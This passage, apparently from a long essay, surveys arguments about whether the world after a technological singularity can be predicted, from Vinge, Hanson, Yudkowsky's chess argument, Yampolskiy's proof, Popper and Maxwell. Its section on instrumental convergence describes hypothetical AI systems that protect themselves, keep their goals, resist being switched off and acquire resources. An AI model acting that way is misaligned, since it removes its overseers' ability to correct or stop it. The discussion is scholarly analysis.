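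His other reason was that "horizon" suggests that the same people approach and pass it. A four-cell embryo becomes a child, and the child includes everything the embryo was, but Vinge found it odd to say that the embryo had moved on to better things. He expected minds that could merge and divide to undermine the idea of a persisting self in much the same way. This is a reason to doubt that "we" would be there afterwards, but what will be there might still be predictable, just as a biologist can predict quite a lot about how an embryo will develop.

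### Whether superior minds would decide everything

The first premise is that superhuman minds will control events. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More quotes Vinge as saying that the human race "will no longer be at center stage" and that those other intelligences will drive the world.

Nielsen thought this far from certain, even if such minds exist. He defined a "Dominant AI" as one that seizes control of every area in which humans consider their own dominance important. High intelligence does not imply an interest in seizing control, and he gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on how one defines "dominant", because they mostly occupy different niches. Superintelligent machines might likewise dominate some niche that people barely use. In this case, which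 Nielsen called "Limited AI", some parts of human life would go on much as before and be about as predictable as they are now.

Vinge found the comparison with bacteria especially interesting and agreed that humans and superhumans could plausibly coexist in the same area. He thought people might not recognise the machines as intelligent and might take them for another force of nature. The machines might also want to live somewhere else, and he suggested the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. He cautioned, however, that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in our part of the universe.

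The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford went further than Nielsen. He expected most people to take no part in the singularity and barely notice it, since any group that raced ahead would still depend on everyone else for physical power and protection. Vinge disagreed because he thought the superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure.

The example of bacteria is only partly reassuring. People do not compete with bacteria for jobs or territory, but they have changed living conditions for many of them with antibiotics, sewers and refrigerators. Bacteria could not have predicted these changes, and people made most of them for reasons other than dominating bacteria. Limited AI would leave human affairs predictable only if its side effects were also small.

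Nielsen's condition still matters, because Vinge's argument limits prediction only for the parts of the future that superhuman minds decide or strongly affect. If they took over scientific research but left family life alone, people today could know almost nothing about the physics of 2100 and still make sensible guesses about family life that year.

Nielsen also disputed the step from the premises to the conclusion. What happens depends on what minds choose and on what is physically possible, and people can study the second without knowing anything about the first. He gave three examples of limits that apply to any mind, dominant or not:

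- In 1905 Einstein published the special theory of relativity. It implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, which is a strong reason to think such signals impossible.
- In 1982 two groups of physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proof used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s.
- Computer scientists have shown that a problem called Succinct Circuit Value has no efficient solution. It asks for the output of a circuit that may be exponentially larger than its description, so even fairly small descriptions can require an impossible amount of computing. (Nielsen says the proof also covers quantum computers. Most experts would expect this to be true, but nobody has proved it.)

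The second example is the most encouraging for forecasters because it shows that a limit on future technology can follow from existing knowledge, even if nobody has worked it out yet. Nielsen used the name "Defeatist Hypothesis" for the opposite view, that prediction is pointless because new technology will bring about anything the laws of physics allow. He replied that people do not yet know what those laws allow. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success. He now accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that cannot be attained.

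Each of these limits rules out outcomes, as in the third row of the table above, so together they refute the claim that nothing can be known. But we can learn little from them about the things most people would ask. Nielsen himself called them arguably not so interesting, and was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop. People are bad at forecasting those even within their own society.

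### Goldfish and insects

Vinge supported the second premise mainly by analogy. In 1993 he compared the coming change to the difference between humans and the lower animals, and elsewhere he compared humans among posthumans to goldfish among humans. Fifteen years later, in an interview published in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he again used the goldfish comparison, saying that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

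Hanson objected that the analogy assumes all minds lie on a single scale, with each unable to understand minds far above it. Theories of language, logic and computation instead distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Animals have impressive skills but very limited powers of abstraction. In his view, goldfish fail to understand us mainly because, unlike humans, they cannot understand anything abstractly. He added that Vinge had needed present-day concepts of mind to work out how strange future minds might be.

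So Hanson expected our view of the future to fade gradually with distance, as it always has, rather than end at a wall. He granted that new kinds of minds might "somewhat thicken the fog of possibilities" that already obscures the future. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, an earlier post to the same list, Hanson (1998) described how researchers could use what they know about human, animal and computer minds to imagine a "zoo of possible minds", then ask which of them people will be able to build, who will want them, and which will win out in competition. The idea of an incomprehensible god implies that this work is futile, because the minds that matter most will depend on concepts that nobody now has and perhaps nobody can have.

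Hanson is right that goldfish, unlike humans, cannot think abstractly. But a goldfish also knows almost nothing about human society, and it could not keep track of an interview even if someone supplied the concepts. A human facing a superintelligence might share both of these other handicaps to some extent. Hanson also cannot rule out a second line, as far above human abstraction as abstraction is above the goldfish. He saw little reason to believe in one, but the same would presumably be true of any creature below such a line.

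Hal Finney pointed out that insects probably do not understand anything, so it is misleading to say that they fail to understand humans. To make the analogy fair, he replaced understanding with the working model of the world that insects have built into their instincts. A butterfly's model, for example, lets it find flowers, rest when it needs to and avoid predators. Finney then asked whether this model predicts human behaviour at the same level of detail.

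Finney thought that a butterfly predicts human behaviour reasonably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is sensible with humans because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches do even better, since they live off humans successfully. None of these animals can predict human politics, but they don't need to. By analogy, Finney expected people to predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding posthuman thoughts.

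The argument works against strong unpredictability, because a crude model can be useful without matching the mind it describes. It is less reassuring about how well humans would do. Butterflies fear large animals because the less fearful ones got eaten over millions of years, and people have no such history with superhuman minds. Instinct also fails insects when humans do something new. Moths circle electric lights until they die, and the first cockroaches to meet an insecticide had no instinct to avoid it, even though it could kill them. Cockroaches survived as a species through their numbers and fast breeding, not foresight, and humans could not do the same.

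Participants in the debate had by then compared humans to goldfish, chimpanzees, insects, bacteria and embryos. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, complained that "battling analogies" can never settle the dispute, and said the alternative was to argue about how a specific AI would develop. The complaint is fair, since each analogy assumes what is in question. To infer from the goldfish analogy that superhuman minds would baffle us, we have to assume that they differ from ours in the way ours differ from a goldfish's, and nobody has observed a superhuman mind to check this.

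### Whether human understanding is general

Yudkowsky claimed that we would be unable to comprehend "Powers", a term from Vinge's fiction for superhuman minds. In reply, Sullivan argued that there is no second line.

Sullivan began with a picture from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which a square stands for all truths and a branching tree inside it stands for the truths that a formal procedure can reach. Sullivan used the tree to represent everything humans have learned. A newborn Power might find every branch obvious and quickly add several more layers, but those layers would still be inside the square, and a broad-minded human with enough time could follow them.

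He then appealed to the theory of computation. A universal computer can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Many people seem able to act as universal computers, at least with pencil and paper. If so, a Power would differ from a human only in degree, as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes, a factor of about 4,000. A difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence of anything that far above us. He concluded, in what he called a very vague thesis, that all undamaged humans and other thinking beings "share the same area of comprehensibility", though he noted that he might never find out if this was wrong.

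In a passage Hanson quotes in *Incomprehensible Minds*, Sullivan adds that believers in incomprehensible AI are inconsistent, because they rely on the theory of computation to show that a machine can think at all and then suppose that the machine will do something no universal computer could.

The weakness of this argument is the phrase "enough time". If a machine performs 10<sup>15</sup> steps a second, a person tracing its work at one step a second would need about 32 million years to follow one second of it. Even then the person might understand nothing, just as someone can follow a recipe for long division without knowing why it works. Universality guarantees that a human could in principle go through the same steps, but comprehension also requires understanding their purpose.

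The physicist David Deutsch later made a bolder claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls humans "universal explainers" because he thinks they can create any explanation that any mind can. In his view, people can use computers to make up for another mind's greater speed or better memory. He argues that to say a mind could understand things humans could not, even with such help, is to say that part of the world has no explanation, which he regards as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

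Deutsch's second step is doubtful. Something might have a good, non-supernatural explanation that some minds can find and others cannot. To rule this out, he has to assume that there is only one kind of explaining mind, which is close to what he is trying to prove. His first step also changes the subject slightly, because people with enough added memory and speed may no longer be the "present humans" of the prediction sense. He and Vinge could both be right about such people, since Vinge thought that augmented participants might cope easily with the change.

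A larger problem with using Sullivan or Deutsch against Vinge is that people may be able to understand something they could not have foreseen. An able physicist of 1700 could have learned how a transistor works from a good teacher in a few years, but no physicist of the time foresaw it. *Re: The Singularity* makes a related point. A detailed understanding of a far faster mind might be out of date by the time people reached it, much as an old processor might still be working on a code after a newer one, which changes the key every day, had already replaced it. The post insists that this would still be understanding, but it would come too late to predict what the mind would do.

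If all general minds can understand the same things, then people who lived through the singularity could, in principle, eventually understand the world after it. This would refute the idea that posthuman thought is permanently closed to us. It barely affects weak unpredictability, because a forecaster today has neither the time to learn what posthumans would know nor anyone to teach it.

### What Vinge gave up

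Vinge was surprised that critics focused on his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. People he talked to usually doubted that a machine could ever equal a human mind, but these critics mostly accepted that one could.

Vinge wrote that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher ones at least in a general way, only an intuition. He also admitted that several of his reasons for the intuition depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, in particular that they would resemble large distributed computer systems. The intuition still led him to support the strong version of the claim, but the version he was prepared to defend was "the mild form", that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable. He also told Sullivan that he did not expect superhumans to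 discover first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers.

He also said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. In the version he described, the self-aware part of a superhuman, which makes the decisions, is no more intelligent than a person. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and a superhuman might simply have far more of this unconscious processing, which would correlate vast amounts of information. It would seem a lot like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

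This is a substantial concession, because we might understand what such a creature wanted and how it weighed its options, and still be unable to guess what its intuition would tell it. The second premise doesn't distinguish between these two abilities. The companies that Sullivan regarded as superhuman already work like this, since a chief executive with an ordinary mind relies on more information than one person could process. Outsiders regularly forecast what companies will do, with mixed results.

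Vinge's own practice also fits the mild claim better than the strong one. He attached to his replies a short 1996 essay about life after the singularity, in which he calls this world in a sense beyond human knowing and then describes it. Billions of linked reasoning nodes, many of them superhuman, merge to work on hard problems and split up again into minds of perhaps merely human size. Competition continues, but the losers' knowledge survives, much as bacteria pass genes to one another or the staff of a failed company take their skills elsewhere. Vinge called this one "possible flavor of unknowability". He could well be wrong about all of it, but he evidently thought some futures more plausible than others, which counts as prediction under Nielsen's definition.

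Vinge's later statements show that he never entirely abandoned the claim that humans cannot predict what lies beyond the singularity. In *Vernor Vinge*, Brand summarises a talk in which the far side of the singularity is still unknowable. In the 2008 interview, Vinge told Orban that he was probably "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people. Neither source contains a new argument for the strong claim, so it remains an intuition, as he called it in 1998.

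The mild claim held up well in the debate, partly because it is so limited. Hanson wrote to the email list that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson had already conceded that the future might become somewhat harder to predict, so the two men now disagreed about how much harder.

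They also disagreed about timing. Hanson observed that most thoughtful people would accept Vinge's conclusion if it were about the next billion years. Superhuman machines may well appear in that time, and few people would claim to know what their world would be like. Vinge expected the first superhuman mind within a few decades, and an equally strange world within a few years of that. The goldfish argument and the replies to it have no bearing on those dates, which depend on how quickly such minds would remake themselves and the world. A slow enough transition would let forecasters revise their predictions as it went along.

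## Predicting outcomes without predicting actions

Vinge's argument assumed that you can't predict what a mind will choose unless you can think at its level. In 2007 Yudkowsky illustrated the strong form of this claim with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. He argued that to know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as it did. A year later he used chess to show that a weaker player can still predict who will win without predicting the moves.

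### The chess argument

If a beginner could predict every move Deep Blue was about to make, she could play those moves herself and play as well as Deep Blue. She doesn't play that well, so she cannot predict the moves. Deep Blue's own programmers couldn't predict them either. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, people who build an agent better than themselves can no longer predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

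But the programmers knew that Deep Blue would try to win, and they had good reason to think it would succeed. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this combination, in which an observer becomes less sure of an agent's actions and more sure of their outcome as the agent gets smarter.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means for a poor chess player to believe that Kasparov is better than Mr. G, an ordinary grandmaster. The poor player can only guess that each man will make the best move he himself can see, so he makes the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is better changes only his forecast of the result. In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, and doesn't even need to know where they start, yet he confidently expects to reach the airport.

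Chess ratings put numbers on this. In the Elo system, which Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, describes, a player rated x points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−x/400</sup>),

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. For a gap of 800 points, 10<sup>−2</sup> is 0.01, and 1/1.01 is about 0.99. That is the gap between a good club player at 2,000 and a player at 2,800, a rating that only eleven people had reached when Regan wrote. The last column of the table gives the uncertainty about the winner in bits, on the simplifying assumption that no game ends in a draw.

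| Rating gap | Stronger side's expected score | Uncertainty about the winner (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

The club player's uncertainty about the moves is far greater. A typical position has between 30 and 40 legal moves. Say that he can narrow them down to four and has no idea which of the four his opponent will choose. That leaves him 2 bits short on every move, or 80 bits over a game of 40 moves, which is a thousand times his uncertainty about who will win. (The formula may slightly flatter the favourite. Regan reports that players with a 200-point advantage score a little under 75% in practice.)

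A chess player can expect to lose to Deep Blue while knowing little about which moves it will make. Arbital explains this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities the player would give to Deep Blue's moves in that position. The player would forecast each move the same way for both programs, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a fair chance against RandomBlue.

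Suppose the observer gives 5% of the probability on each turn to moves that look like blunders to him. RandomBlue would then get through 40 moves without playing one in only about 13% of games (0.95<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.13). Deep Blue may play such moves too, but only when it has calculated that they are good. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, the observer should conclude that he overlooked something and is worse off than he thought. If RandomBlue makes one, he should think his chances have improved. He can predict the outcome because he knows how Deep Blue selects its moves, which a list of move probabilities doesn't include.

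A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that people can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, whatever path it takes, and nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. Another reader answered that you can work out where the ball will finish from the probabilities for each bounce, but you can't work out that Kasparov will win from the probabilities for each of his moves. A third compared Kasparov to a thermostat set to 20°C, which makes the temperature of a room predictable although no one can say when the heating will come on. That comparison is closer, and it shows that this kind of predictability doesn't require intelligence. The result is predictable because something corrects for whatever would otherwise prevent it.

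### When the forecast fails

The forecast depends on knowing what the agent wants, how good it is at getting it, and that no equally strong rival opposes it.

A grandmaster playing an eight-year-old might decide to let her win. The Elo formula would give him an expected score above 0.99, but he would lose. His skill would make the forecast worse, because a weak player trying to lose might win by accident.

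If we know a player's goal but he is a stranger with no rating, we may have no basis for forecasting the result. Suppose he is equally likely to be 800 rating points stronger or weaker than his opponent. His expected score is the average of 0.99 and 0.01, which is 0.5, the same as if we knew nothing about either player.

When two equally strong chess programs play each other, each has a known goal and proven competence, and the expected score is 0.5. The result may still be predictable, because most experts believe that perfect play from both sides leads to a draw. The stronger the two equal programs are, the more confidently one can predict a draw. But two equal rivals competing for a market or a territory may have no equivalent of a draw.

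Competence also doesn't help if the goal is out of reach. Arbital notes that nobody can play at a superhuman level in a simple game where people already know the best play. In noughts and crosses, for example, even the most intelligent player can do no better than draw against an opponent who knows how to play.

All of these conditions are harder to meet for a superintelligence than for Deep Blue. A chess rating summarises many past games, but the first superintelligence would have no record at its own level, so people would have to judge its ability from tests or from its design. Its goal might be unknown, or known only in words. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes a 1998 comment in which Bostrom argued that, to predict the world after the singularity, it might be enough to know the values of the superintelligence's creators, because technology would let it shape the world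 to match them. But Bostrom also admitted that someone who knew it wanted as much pleasure as possible would still not know which arrangement of matter produces the most. A value like pleasure has no equivalent of the chess rules that define exactly which positions are wins.

Outcomes are also easier to rule out when a system acts in a narrow domain. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do with its pieces, but knows that it will not reach out and knock over the board. The novice can be confident of this because they know what the program is connected to. A system that acts in the world at large is not confined in this way, so an observer has to find other limits on what it can do.

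### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the first half of the chess argument into an impossibility proof. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
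2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof in *Unpredictability of AI* shows only that people cannot predict every decision a smarter agent makes, which is less than the title suggests. If a machine made the same decision as a sensible person in 999 cases out of 1,000 and a better one in the last, it would be smarter and the proof would hold, but the person could still predict 99.9% of its decisions. The journal version's subtitle, "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent", is more exact.

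Someone who can predict a machine's actions is also not necessarily as smart as the machine. A person might know what it will do because it publishes an honest plan, and reading a plan takes less intelligence than making one. Or the person might do the machine's calculations by hand. A commenter on Arbital's entry asks whether someone could find Deep Blue's exact move by working through its program on paper. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue examined something like 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need over 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its computation. The proof therefore rules out only complete prediction by people who rely on their own thinking and finish in time to use the answer. This is still a real limit, because people want that kind of prediction for most purposes.

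Yampolskiy also cites older results from computer science. Rice's theorem, for instance, shows that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem covers programs of every kind, not only superintelligent ones, and it is still possible to prove things about a particular program.

He says that people may still do better than chance at statistical prediction, and he gives a physical example of how some prediction can remain possible. Some processes are computationally irreducible, which means that the only way to find out exactly what they will do is to run them. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied such processes in cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that even some irreducible processes become predictable when described by their large-scale patterns instead of their individual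 cells. It is an open question whether a society of superhuman minds would be predictable in this way, but unpredictable details alone would not rule it out.

Two of Yampolskiy's other remarks go beyond the proof. He suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the one who predicts and the one who acts. That may be right for moves, but the Elo table shows the reverse for results, where the larger gap leaves less uncertainty. He concludes as well that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever. This doesn't follow from the proof alone. An engineer who knew that every action open to a system was harmless would not need to know which one it would take. (For a system with many ways to act on the world, nobody knows how to establish that.)

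### Limits from physics and computation

Nielsen's three limits, on signalling faster than light, copying unknown quantum states and solving intractable problems, apply to any agent, whatever its goals. Some let us predict more than others about the world after a singularity.

The speed of light allows the most exact forecasts. Suppose a superintelligence appears on Earth in 2100. In 2200 it cannot have affected anything more than 100 light years away, whatever it has discovered in the meantime. If it sends a colony to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, it will have to wait about eight and a half years for the answer to any question it sends there. Any mind spread over several stars must therefore let its parts act alone for years at a time. Bostrom made a bolder forecast in 1998. He expected colonisation to spread in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of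 light. Physics sets only the upper limit. The claim that anything would spread at close to that speed is a claim about motives, and is discussed with the instrumental goals below.

If two people exchange a key in the form of quantum states, an eavesdropper cannot copy those states and has to disturb them, which the two can detect. This holds however intelligent the eavesdropper is. The eavesdropper might still find a flaw in the equipment or bribe the operator, so the forecast covers only one line of attack and does not guarantee that secrets will be safe.

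Faster machines help little with intractable problems. If the work doubles each time a problem gets one unit larger, a computer a million times as fast can solve problems only about 20 units larger in the same time, since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. Results of this kind concern perfect solutions to the hardest cases, and an agent can outdo others without such solutions, so the results may limit a superintelligence less than they seem to. Regan explains that chess on ever larger boards, without the rule that ends a game after 50 uneventful moves, is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Even on the ordinary board, complete tables of perfect play stop at seven pieces and fill 140 terabytes. Yet programs nowhere near perfect play beat every human.

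All of these forecasts also assume that the laws people rely on are correct. An Arbital entry that Yampolskiy quotes gives the obvious objection: people of the tenth century could not have set limits on what people of the twentieth would do, so why should ours be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe? The same entry gives a reason for more confidence in well-tested fields. Chemists understand in great detail how chemical reactions work and why, so they can expect that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent will not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. This answers the objection well for chemistry but less well for, say, human psychology, where people keep discovering new ways to influence one another and nobody has a list of what is impossible.

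These limits are still the most reliable forecasts available. Because no superintelligence will travel faster than light, we can calculate the largest region it could occupy in 2200, but not whether there will be people in it.

### Goals that serve almost any purpose

The chess forecast fails if the goal is unknown, and a superintelligence's goal may well be. The thesis of instrumental convergence still allows some predictions, because some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final one. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom gave a similar list in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). For example, a machine designed to prove theorems and one designed to make paperclips have different final goals, but both can do more with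 more electricity, and neither can do anything if switched off.

Arbital gives the argument in reverse. If people found a giant alien machine with hard metal pipes and superconducting cables, they could recognise that it moved energy efficiently, and infer that somebody had designed it well, without knowing what the energy was for. So an observer can be more confident about an agent's intermediate goals than about its final ones.

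A small example shows where the tendency comes from. An agent can go left, which leads to state A, or right, which lets it choose between states B, C and D. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's preferences, and considers each of the four states equally likely to be its favourite, should expect it to go right with a probability of three quarters. This is better than a blind guess between left and right, but even after learning that the agent went right, the observer has no basis for predicting which of B, C and D it will choose. The three-quarters figure also depends on the assumption that all four states are equally likely to be the favourite, and people who build AI systems don't pick their goals at random.

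Recent philosophical work has narrowed the thesis. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to do. He found a bias towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires, and having more choices later, but not towards the other items on Bostrom's list. Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) concludes that the claim that agents tend to pursue power is at least partly true but may not predict much, because it is often impossible to say which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. A politician might gain more from ten thousand votes than from a power station, while a machine that wants to compute digits of π would choose the power station. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts better for agents with a good chance of near-total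 power. That seems right, since such an agent could use its power to get either the votes or the power station.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the claim that a rational agent preserves its goals. They argue that a machine that wants to collect stamps and then drops that goal is never irrational about means, because afterwards it no longer wants stamps and so is not failing to pursue any goal it has. A defender of the claim can reply that a machine that judges each action by how many stamps will result would refuse to drop the goal, because dropping it leads to fewer stamps. For a forecaster, whether rationality requires this refusal matters less than whether people build machines that choose this way.

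Yampolskiy, by contrast, writes that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, which may all reduce to a drive to become as intelligent as possible. The later work does not support so strong a claim. Even Bostrom warned that convergence would not make a superintelligence's behaviour easy to predict, because it might pursue a familiar goal, such as acquiring resources, by means nobody had thought of. A forecaster who accepts the thesis can say that a superintelligence will probably want more energy, but not how much it will take, when, or from whom.

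### Economic reasoning and *The Age of Em*

When two chess players are equally strong, an observer can't predict which will win, but competition can still make some outcomes predictable. If many agents compete and none controls the rest, those that waste resources lose out to those that don't, so an observer can predict a good deal about the survivors without knowing what they think. Bostrom made this point in 1998, although he suspected that there might not be several independent agents.

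Hanson took the idea much further in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book-length forecast of a single scenario. An em is an emulation of a particular person's brain. Hanson assumed that ems would arrive before other machines could do most human jobs, that nobody would understand them well enough to redesign them much, and that competition would face few restraints. He based the rest of the forecast mostly on standard economics and physics.

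Hanson's wage forecast shows the method. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to run an em whose work earns $10 an hour. Anyone who makes another copy gains $9 an hour, so people keep making copies until the growing supply of workers pushes pay down to just over $1. Ems would therefore earn about what it costs to run them. As in his earlier growth model, ordinary humans would need capital to live on.

Hanson predicted that ems would live in dense cities because the speed of light limits how quickly they can communicate. He expected a typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. A person in conversation begins to notice a delay of around a tenth of a second. For an em running at that speed, the equivalent delay is a ten-thousandth of a second on an ordinary clock. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a round trip between ems 15 kilometres apart, so ems who want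 to talk without annoying delays have to live within about that distance of one another.

The book covers work, friendship, law and religion at the same level of detail, which is far greater than that of any forecast based on physical limits or instrumental goals. Hanson expected most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, chosen for their productivity, and the economy to double every month or so. He thought the whole era might last only a year or two of calendar time before something else replaced it.

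Hanson could go into such detail because ems are human. He assumed there would be no minds of a better kind, so he could use what psychologists and economists know about people. His book is therefore good evidence against the view that enormous speed and numbers by themselves make a society unforeseeable, but it barely addresses Vinge's claim about minds different in kind. The economic argument still applies to such minds if they compete, but it may fail if they merge or coordinate so well that competition ends.

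The detail also makes the whole forecast less likely to come true. If a forecast depends on six independent assumptions and each has an 80% chance of being right, all six hold only about 26% of the time. Hanson claimed only that, if his key assumptions held, his analysis had at least a 30% chance of being a useful guide to what happened. But parts of a forecast can be right even if the rest is wrong. If other machines take over most jobs before anyone emulates a brain, nearly everything in the book about em clans and em friendship is irrelevant. The argument about wages still applies, because it requires only that workers can be copied cheaply and compete in a market.

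## How fast change and new knowledge limit prediction

A forecast can fail even if nobody involved is cleverer than the forecaster. Someone may make a discovery that changes the course of events, or a small error in the starting data may grow until the forecast is useless. Both problems get worse when events move faster, so they could limit prediction even if Vinge was wrong about superhuman minds.

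### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against theories that claim to find the laws of history and forecast its course from them. He called such theories historicist, and Marx's was his main target. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out Popper's argument in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
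2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history that forecasts events as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism fails, because it aims at such a theory.

Thomas Malthus, for example, forecast mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. He could not have known how much farming would improve. McDonough adds that Marx undermined his own forecast that capitalism would collapse, because capitalists could read his books and change their practices to prevent it. A published forecast is itself new knowledge, and people may act on it in ways that make it false.

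Popper found the second step convincing in itself because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could state today a theory that physicists will discover in 2050 would already have discovered it. He admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had one elsewhere. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by the blogger naimisha_forest, quotes his summary of the proof, which is that no predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

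If Popper is right, even a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries. But his proof does not rule out predicting the discoveries of others. A teacher can often predict what a pupil will work out next week, and a superintelligence might likewise predict that humans will discover something it already knows.

*Popper and the Course of History*, an article in the free-market Mises Institute's Mises Wire, objects that the second step is true only by definition. A professor could correctly tell a class before an exam that nobody can answer questions they don't know the answers to, but that wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Popper likewise defines future knowledge as what nobody knows yet, which doesn't show that there will be any new knowledge.

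This objection weakens Popper's argument less than it seems to, because the argument is conditional ("if there is such a thing as growing human knowledge") and the article's author agrees that knowledge will keep growing. But the premise that knowledge grows comes from observing the past, so Popper was wrong to say that he had refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons".

### Forecasts that survive the argument

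Popper accepted forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". An economist can estimate what a tax cut would do to output over the next year without knowing whether the government will cut taxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought most predictions in natural science were of this kind. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating the same motions. Human society is not isolated and does not repeat itself in this way, so the ability to predict eclipses is no reason to expect that we can predict revolutions.

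People can also forecast that they will know more about something without knowing what they will learn. In 1986 astronomers knew that they would learn far more about Neptune when the *Voyager 2* probe passed it three years later, but not that the probe would find plumes erupting from Neptune's moon Triton. In a similar example from the Mises Wire article, people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one.

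Forecasts of totals avoid the problem in the same way. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year, although nobody can describe the inventions. Such estimates usually depend on trends, and Popper warned that a trend is not a law, because it can reverse when the conditions behind it change. Chislenko made the same point in 1998 by joking that he and his son had worked out how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

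Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a trend in Popper's sense, and so was the population growth behind the doomsday equation. Popper accepted that trends like these can still be useful in practice.

Popper's third step is therefore too broad. He conceded in the same preface that his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it. If machines sped up research, new knowledge would affect more of history, and his argument would rule out predicting more of the future. However, if a discovery takes twenty years to change most people's lives, forecasters who hear of it have twenty years' notice of its effects, even though they could not have foreseen the discovery itself.

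### Maxwell's singular points

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described the other problem, the growth of small errors, in *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, a talk he gave to a Cambridge discussion club in 1873. He called a system stable if a tiny change in its present state makes only a tiny difference later, and unstable if a tiny change can make a large difference within a limited time. People's knowledge of the present is never perfectly accurate, so they cannot predict what an unstable system will do.

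One of Maxwell's examples is light passing through certain crystals. A slight change in the direction of the incoming ray normally causes a slight change in the outgoing one, but near two special directions it sends the light along a very different path. His everyday examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, the spark that starts a forest fire and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". In each of these, a small push releases a large store of energy.

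Maxwell called such states singular points, 85 years before Ulam wrote of a singularity in history. He also thought that beings of higher rank have more singular points, so that people have more than simpler organisms. If this pattern extended to superhuman minds, they would be less predictable than people, but Maxwell offers no evidence that it holds even among the organisms he knew.

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* connects Maxwell's singular points with the technological singularity, whose outcomes it calls "practically impossible to foresee". Maxwell himself thought prediction was much less limited, because singular points were isolated and took up almost none of a life. People could still predict the behaviour of crowds, and of individuals with settled characters. He compared a singular point to a watershed from which a traveller may descend into either of two valleys. Someone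 standing there can't predict which valley the traveller will enter, but can describe both. Vinge, by contrast, was worried about outcomes that nobody had thought of.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Maxwell's reassurance fails for systems in which almost every state is unstable. Mathematicians call these systems chaotic, and a standard example is the logistic map, a rule for turning one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

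x<sub>new</sub> = r x(1 − x).

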